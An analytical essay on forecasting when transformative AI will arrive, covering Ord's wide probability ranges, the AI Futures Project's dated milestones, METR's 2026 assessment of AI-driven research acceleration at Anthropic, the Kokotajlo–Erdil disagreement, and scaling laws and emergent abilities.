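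A cleaner comparison comes from *AI Timelines* (2023), a three-hour written dialogue between Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. All three estimated when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Ord observes that their three curves overlap a good deal and have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. He thinks it would be reasonable to blend them by averaging the three probabilities for each date. The medians alone show that the blend is very wide. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of arrival within 4 years, which contributes about 17% to the average. Erdil gave a 50% chance of a wait longer than 40 years, which also contributes about 17%. An 80% interval leaves out only 10% at each end, so the blend's interval must start before year 4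 and finish after year 40.

Erdil had a different reason for his wide forecast. Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much computing power AGI would need and then asked when developers would have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think this kind of model had captured most of what mattered. If it had, his forecast would be close to Cotra's; otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect a much longer wait. He spread his probability over a wide range of dates because his model might be wrong. That reason would apply even to someone who didn't know what other forecasters believed, and it is a stronger basis for a broad range than a tally of their views.

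### How a broad range differs from having no view

Ord doesn't know when general AI will arrive, but he assigns probabilities to a broad range of dates. His position is like that of an insurer who doesn't know whether a particular house will burn down but can still set a premium, because she has a probability that it will. This differs from suspending judgment, which means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. A juror who suspends judgment on whether the defendant is guilty has nothing more to add.

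Philosophers who write about peer disagreement often have in mind cases like the juror's. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes an "equal weight view" on which peers who disagree should split the difference, and says that in typical cases this makes both of them sceptics. They become sceptics when the choice is between yes and no. But if one peer gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 50%, splitting the difference yields 30%, which is enough to justify a great deal of preparation.

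Other philosophers would object that Ord is still too exact, because every probability in his wide range is a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with a question. If someone is 0.75 confident that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, why not 0.75001? A person with an imprecise credence replaces the single number with a set of probability functions, like a committee in which each member has an exact opinion. For the 2023 forecasts, this means keeping all three opinions without averaging them, and saying only that the chance of arrival within four years is somewhere between Erdil's low figure and Kokotajlo's 50%. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this could be a clear-headed choice. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that a definite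 number may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence.

A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows why some people find this attractive. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the reverse. These people seem to want known odds. Someone who averages over the possible mixtures gives blue a probability of one third, the same as red, and so has no reason to prefer either bet. The arrival of AGI by 2030 is much more like drawing a blue marble than a red one, because its odds are unknown.

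Imprecise probabilities can make decisions harder. The safety measure in the previous section was worth buying if the chance of AGI within five years was above 5%. A planner who blends the 2023 forecasts gets at least 17% within four years, so she buys it. But if the members of a planner's committee give probabilities from 2% to 50%, they disagree about whether to buy, and she needs a further rule, such as planning for the most worrying member's estimate. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, accepts that people often have to act before they know the odds, as when engineers design flood defences without knowing how future floods will be distributed. He still prefers imprecise probabilities and examines rules for deciding with them, so the approach needn't lead to paralysis, though decisions then depend more on which rule is chosen.

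Ord could accept part of the criticism and keep his numbers, because a forecaster can give a probability and also say how easily new evidence could change it. His 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038 is the same probability as a fair coin landing heads, but the coin's probability rests on ample evidence, while his could change a lot after one surprising result.

People who are open-minded about dates also need not treat them all as equally likely, and no way of spreading probability across them is neutral. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. If she treats every year alike, she gives it a 4% chance of arriving within five years. If she treats every doubling of the wait alike, so that 1 to 2 years is as likely as 2 to 4 or 4 to 8, she gives it 35%. Both methods look neutral, but they differ almost ninefold on the question a government cares about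 most. Erdil made a related point in the dialogue, saying that it makes little sense to call a distribution "more uncertain" without first picking a typical timescale.

### Planning for more than one date

Ord expects ministers to hear a wide range of dates and pick the one that suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as usual because the experts also think it may stay quiet. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that the town needs an evacuation plan if the eruption could come within a year, since that leaves no time to build earthworks against the lava, and that it should also start on the earthworks if the eruption may be ten years away.

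He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the events are under way. By then, only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

He therefore recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared then. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He is less worried about people who already work on AI risk, and suspects that some of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

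If general AI arrives late, it will call for different preparations because the world will have changed. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China will have had 13 years to build up its chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord concludes that people should be wary of plans that depend on today's leaders, and even more wary of giving up their principles to please them. Following the mood of the field is also risky, because anyone who did so in 2025 would have rebuilt their plans twice. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread through the AI world early that year, and how forecasts then swung back in the second half to later dates than before.

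In Ord's advice on long projects, a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first leaves a five-year book project with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a quick project is worth 1 unit and a five-year project is worth 3 units when finished in time, the long project has an expected value of 2.4 units for Ord and 1.5 for someone who sees a 50% chance of AI within five years, so both should choose it. But Ord accepts that work done now may count for more, because few people are doing it yet. If that doubles the value of the quick project to 2 units, Ord should still choose the long project, while the other person should switch to the quick one.

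He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He has personal reasons to take slow projects seriously. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income and now has more than 10,000 members.

One can accept all of Ord's probabilities and still think that most people should work on early arrival. If AI comes early, the world will be much like the present one, which makes planning easier, and the danger is probably greater. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project is of little use if AI comes in two. Ord grants some of these advantages. He proposes that individuals specialise so that the community as a whole covers every plausible period. Someone who can influence a decision this year should do that, and someone with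 a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't drop it. This is sensible, but his further claim that the community underrates slow work depends on how people divide their time now, which he says he isn't sure of.

The planning advice applies even with an earlier median than Ord's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

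### Is the disagreement good evidence?

Some of the disagreement that Ord cites is only apparent. Amodei was predicting AI smarter than almost all humans and Erdil was predicting the automation of remote work, so the gap between their dates doesn't measure how much they disagreed. But the participants in the 2023 dialogue had agreed on the wording of their question, and their medians still differed tenfold. They may have read "99% of jobs" differently, since customers or the law could require a human for the last few jobs, but that seems unlikely to explain a 36-year gap between their medians.

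A more serious worry is that the experts are not really peers. A researcher who has used an unreleased model has evidence that outsiders lack. Philosophers who defend "steadfast" views hold that it can be rational to keep your opinion after learning that a peer disagrees, and the case for keeping it is stronger when the other person knows less. Track records also differ. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra counted Kokotajlo among a few people whose recorded 2020 views on how AI would develop were more accurate than hers. She still didn't adopt his date, partly because she thought that once he saw how something could be done, he was too quick to expect it within a few years. Their forecasts also weren't independent, since Kokotajlo called Cotra's model his starting point.

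So equal weights are hard to defend, but Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on them. If Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the combined forecast still gives at least a 30% chance of arrival within 4 years and at least a 10% chance of a wait longer than 40. The range becomes narrow only if Erdil's forecast gets almost no weight.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists some general problems with giving way to peers who disagree. A person's beliefs may change whenever other people's opinions do, and widespread disagreement would leave her sceptical about nearly everything. The view that one should give way also seems to undermine itself, since someone who holds it ought to give it up on meeting a peer who rejects it. These problems matter less for forecasts than for philosophical doctrines, because a forecaster who gives way still has a probability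 to act on. They don't apply to Erdil's reason for a wide range, which is that his model might be wrong.

The participants in the dialogue have kept responding to evidence. Ord reports that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Cotra wrote that her dates had moved substantially earlier, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a person a few hours. She was also surprised in the other direction, because she had expected a usable assistant for shopping and booking flights to come first.

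### Is a wide range useful, and is it accurate?

A forecast that runs from 3 years to 100, like Ord's, is very hard to prove wrong, because AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2110 would both fall within it. A forecaster can address this by adding predictions about nearer events, as Kokotajlo and Erdil did when they looked for something to bet on after the dialogue. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, needed engineers to carry out his many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace those engineers within 4 years, and he understood Erdil to think that they probably wouldn't within 15. Kokotajlo proposed that whoever was wrong should move towards the other's view of AGI. Both men could have learned something from the result while keeping very wide distributions for AGI.

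A broad range of dates is also hard to communicate, and Ord only partly solves this problem. He told 80,000 Hours that "We don't know" is the best short summary of when AGI will come, yet many listeners will take that to mean "not soon". Giving his own figures would be safer. "One chance in five within five years, even odds by 2038" is hardly longer, and listeners are much less likely to take it as a reason to relax.

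Finally, a wide distribution can still be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often things happen. Less than three months before their November revision, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development. Even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. The forecasters now estimate a speed-up of about that size, based on a report by the evaluation group METR. Although their dates for AGI spanned decades, a development only weeks away still surprised them. One miss is weak evidence of bad calibration, because events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

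Ranges can also be too wide. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the truth 99% of the time gives too much probability to extreme dates, and anyone who relies on her will take precautions they don't need. Ord's range could be too wide or too narrow, and the date transformative AI arrives will be only one data point for judging it.

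## The case for dated forecasts

Nobody can properly check Toby Ord's range until transformative AI arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project can be corrected much sooner, because they publish dates for several nearer milestones, show how they calculated them, and post a revision every few months.

A forecaster who has published a number finds out when it is badly wrong, which is unlikely with a forecast as vague as "not for a while". Publishing the method also lets critics dispute a particular step. Visitors to the project's website can replace the forecasters' inputs with their own, which they can't do with Sutskever's estimate of "5 to 20" years. A sceptic who thinks AI barely helps programmers, for example, can enter that assumption and see how much time it adds.

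The project forecasts three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the project's standard for AGI.

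In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not count against their forecasts.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
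| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agree on how soon an Automated Coder could come, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

### From a time horizon to a date

The project's original method starts from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length means the time skilled people need, though the model may be much quicker. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. If a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, its 50% time horizon is five hours.

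Forecasters like the measure because it has grown fairly steadily. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the recent trend now looks more like tenfold growth a year, but the pace will probably slow again as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing budget.

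To get a date, a forecaster also has to choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The number of doublings still to come is log₂(target ÷ current horizon), and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait. Take a model with a 16-hour horizon, and compare a doubling time of 105 days with the old one of seven months:

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 105 days each | Wait at 7 months each |
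|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (about one working year) | 7.0 | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 6,000 hours (about three working years) | 8.6 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

Tripling the target adds a year at most, while using the old trend instead of the new one adds at least two.

Kokotajlo changed both inputs in the spring (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because newly tested models had kept to the faster trend. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, that second change brings the date forward by about six months. The change to the horizon was a judgement, since nobody has measured the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

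By August the forecasters were openly dissatisfied with the method. Lifland and colleagues wrote that no finite horizon might be enough. They added that people disagree strongly about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, which could happen if someone who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one. If the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 1.5 years, compared with 2 years at a constant rate. The horizon becomes infinite after 2.9 years, so the choice of target hardly matters.

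Long horizons are also expensive to measure, because a 2,000-hour task means paying a skilled person for a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved rapidly.

### From faster programmers to a date

The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Raising the target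 to 32, the median in the project's full model, delays the date by less than four months.

The starting value matters more, and the evidence for it conflicts. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a later experiment, which METR (2026) reported in February, AI saved developers from the original group about 18% of their time and new recruits about 4%, though both results were also compatible with no effect. METR thinks these figures are too low, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were more likely to drop out of the experiment. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, reported an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo's calculation gives May 2029 for a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for a starting uplift of 4.

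Workers may well overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gains in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Kokotajlo answers that a constant bias would not explain why reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

The project's third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which can also mislead. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increases, their combined revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth speeds up.

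All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters called a somewhat encouraging sign.

### Adding the speed-up from AI research

A company with an Automated Coder still needs people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the forecasters call "research taste". But the company will make progress faster than before, and that progress will improve the AI that does the research. The project's full model simulates this feedback loop.

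In a simplified example, the trend puts a milestone two years away, but AI doubles the pace of progress after one year. The second year's worth of progress then takes six months, so the milestone arrives after 18 months. In August the forecasters revised their model to reflect that developers must train a new AI system before they can benefit from better algorithms. This change makes an extremely fast acceleration less likely.

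A forecaster can easily count the speed-up from AI twice. If AI was already helping researchers during the recent trend, extrapolating that trend includes some of the help, and adding a separate speed-up counts it again. To avoid this, the forecaster has to know how much of the current pace comes from AI, and until November outsiders had little good evidence of that.

### How the dates have moved

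| Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecasts, with the date he made each |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026), during 2027 (November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), around mid-2029 (April 2026), 35–65% likely before 2028 (November 2026, all forecasters) |

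Comparing dates across milestones is misleading. In August Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in late 2027, and in November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The dates are similar, but the second milestone is much harder, and his date for it had come forward by around a year. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder has also moved earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

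The forecasters made the April revision mainly because the time horizon was growing faster and Kokotajlo had lowered the target. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept insisting that automated research was near. The November revision came mainly from a single report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders had been trying to infer AI's contribution from whatever the companies released. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from this that, if the code was as good and concise as before, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

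Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

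METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

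When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the acceleration is partly an illusion, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

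Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

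METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. The timing was delicate for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

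Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a figure below 2, because its safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where the pace of progress doubles. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private estimate was only just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

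### Cotra's reading of the report

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil, now works at METR. She did not contribute to the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold and that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation has three steps.

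1. **Progress comes from two sources.** Developers use more computation in training, and they find better algorithms, which make each unit of computation go further. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four while computation still contributes one requires three units from algorithms. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computation, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
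2. **Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments.** She assumes that the two matter equally and that output rises with the square root of each. Researchers with the same computing power must then get through 4 times as much work to double their output, and 9 times as much to triple it.
3. **Easy ideas run out sooner.** When researchers work faster, they reach the harder problems earlier, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra suggests that the necessary speed-up may now be about tenfold.

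Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. If each gain speeds up the next, Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The second step depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to computation. If labour counts for two thirds and computation for one third, the range of 4 to 9 falls to about 3 to 5. If labour counts for only one third, it rises to between 8 and 27. Cotra infers the tenfold figure from METR's estimate that progress has doubled, so the figure is not independent evidence for that estimate. The staff's reports are independent, but workers tend to overstate such gains.

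### The forecasters' response

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's report. They took METR's figures to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

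| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

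The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. The full model includes it, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

Other people gave dates in the same month. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dwarkesh Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has long argued that current models are poor at learning on the job. He answers critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

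Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift toward earlier dates is justified but worries that some people have overreacted, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Past measurements are noisy, and a small error in estimating how quickly progress is accelerating can change the forecast date substantially.

### Why Erdil expects a later date

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. On 27 November he and Kokotajlo discussed the difference between their forecasts on Patel's podcast. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

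Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed while AI systems find more efficient ways to use it. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the loop would continue that long. He gives this scenario a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

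The loop could fizzle out if the remaining ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve, while the computing power for testing those ideas stays the same. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when each takes 30% less time than the one before, and four and a half years when each takes 30% more. METR found that progress has sped up, but this doesn't show which path AI will follow once computing power stops growing.

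Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that and to remove current weaknesses fairly quickly, including AI's need for far more data than people need to learn the same thing.

Erdil has revised his dates too. In the 2023 dialogue, his median for replacing 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. In an earlier conversation with Patel, in 2025, he argued that AGI would take another three decades. The events differ somewhat, but his dates have clearly moved much earlier. He once said in a conversation for Epoch AI that in 2023 his, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's waits each differed from the next by a factor of about three. The gap between his date and Kokotajlo's has since shrunk from 36 years to 13 or so, but the ratio between their waits is about the same.

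Erdil's later median doesn't imply that people can relax. He and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

### Good updating or fragile models?

Forecasters can have good reasons to change a forecast, and one who kept the same date after learning about METR's findings would need to justify that. A predictable series of revisions is a warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next month should move it now. Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so it has not drifted steadily in one direction. All three of the project's revisions since January 2026 have been toward earlier dates, but three in a row is weak evidence of bias.

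The 4% casts more doubt on the model. Suppose an outsider was 90% confident in August that Kokotajlo's model was sound, and thought that if it was unsound, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had a 50% chance. If she accepts that the speed-up happened, her confidence in the model should fall to about 42%. The forecasters looked for errors, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Meanwhile, they kept using the model, but only the small fraction of its simulations that matched METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, they selected the wrong simulations and their forecast date is much too early.

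The estimate could easily be too high. If the true acceleration is the 1.4 that METR got with all developers' models, and AI accounts for 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so most of the surprise would disappear. The agreement between the project's three methods in August was less reassuring than it looked, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all of them.

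Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that people shocked by METR's report had already made the mistake of not believing public evidence. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the report, and the companies had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their work. His criticism is partly fair, but people had a reason to discount claims from companies that were raising money, and METR gave them an outside judgement.

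The forecasters updated sensibly, but their model is fragile. Publishing the August forecast exposed this fragility, whereas people who had given no number could tell themselves in November that they had expected what happened.

Another test will come at the end of 2027. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then and Erdil gives 5%, which is roughly what their statements imply. An observer who now trusts them equally should put 92% of her trust in Kokotajlo's view if such a system arrives by then, and 68% in Erdil's if it doesn't. For 2027, Erdil predicts that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those predictions would do little to show which of the two is right, because Kokotajlo expects at least as much.

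## Whether new abilities can be foreseen

Erdil's predictions for 2027 are about particular abilities, but the trends that forecasters extrapolate are mostly averages over many tasks, which have been much easier to predict. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation, but its performance on a single task may be no better than guessing across several model sizes and then improve sharply. If the abilities that matter for general AI emerge this way, a forecaster could predict every trend correctly and still be surprised by what the next model can do.

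### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

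Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law. If developers divide their computing budget well between a larger model and longer training, the law is

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

where C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and the vocabulary. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. Some of the trends ran over more than seven orders of magnitude.

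The exponents are small, so reducing the loss substantially takes a very large increase in scale. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Using ten times the computation cuts it by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

The straight power law cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later versions therefore add a floor, L∞, which gives L = L∞ + A ÷ C^α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope varies between experimental settings.

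Researchers have also disagreed about how fast to increase parameters relative to data. Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to increase parameters much faster. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 and other early models had trained on too little text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that poor tuning can hide a scaling law altogether in small models. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, but could fit an accurate one when they tried 256.

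A scaling law predicts one number, the average error on a given kind of text, for models that developers build in roughly the same way. Predicting when models will reach a given error also requires a forecast of how fast developers will add computation. The law also doesn't predict which tasks a model with a given average error will be able to do.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures from this test in November 2026. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. This means that the probability a model gives to the right token, averaged as a geometric mean, rose from 37% to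 47%. Nobody in 2022 could have inferred from a rise of that size that models would solve open mathematical problems.

### The surprises of 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues called this combination of predictable averages and unpredictable abilities paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They worked at Anthropic, and several, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the original scaling laws. They compared abilities to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

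One of their examples was arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. The scores of DeepMind's Gopher jumped similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score about 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

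Ganguli and his colleagues thought that predictable average performance encourages companies to keep building larger models, and that the companies then find it hard to anticipate what those models will do once people use them.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, supplied the usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays close to random up to some scale and then climbs well above it. Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani were among the co-authors, who collected dozens of examples:

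| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (the TruthfulQA test) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
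| Understanding a word's meaning in context (the Word in Context test) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the last row of the table, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. They proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google then built PaLM, which had the same kind of design as GPT-3 but used about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance. The developers' explanation had been plausible but wrong. This case is a reason to doubt claims that current models "fundamentally cannot" do something, although it doesn't show that more computation will fix every failure. Wei and his colleagues counted dozens of other tasks on which even the largest models still did no better than chance, and they had no way to tell which of these tasks models would learn next.

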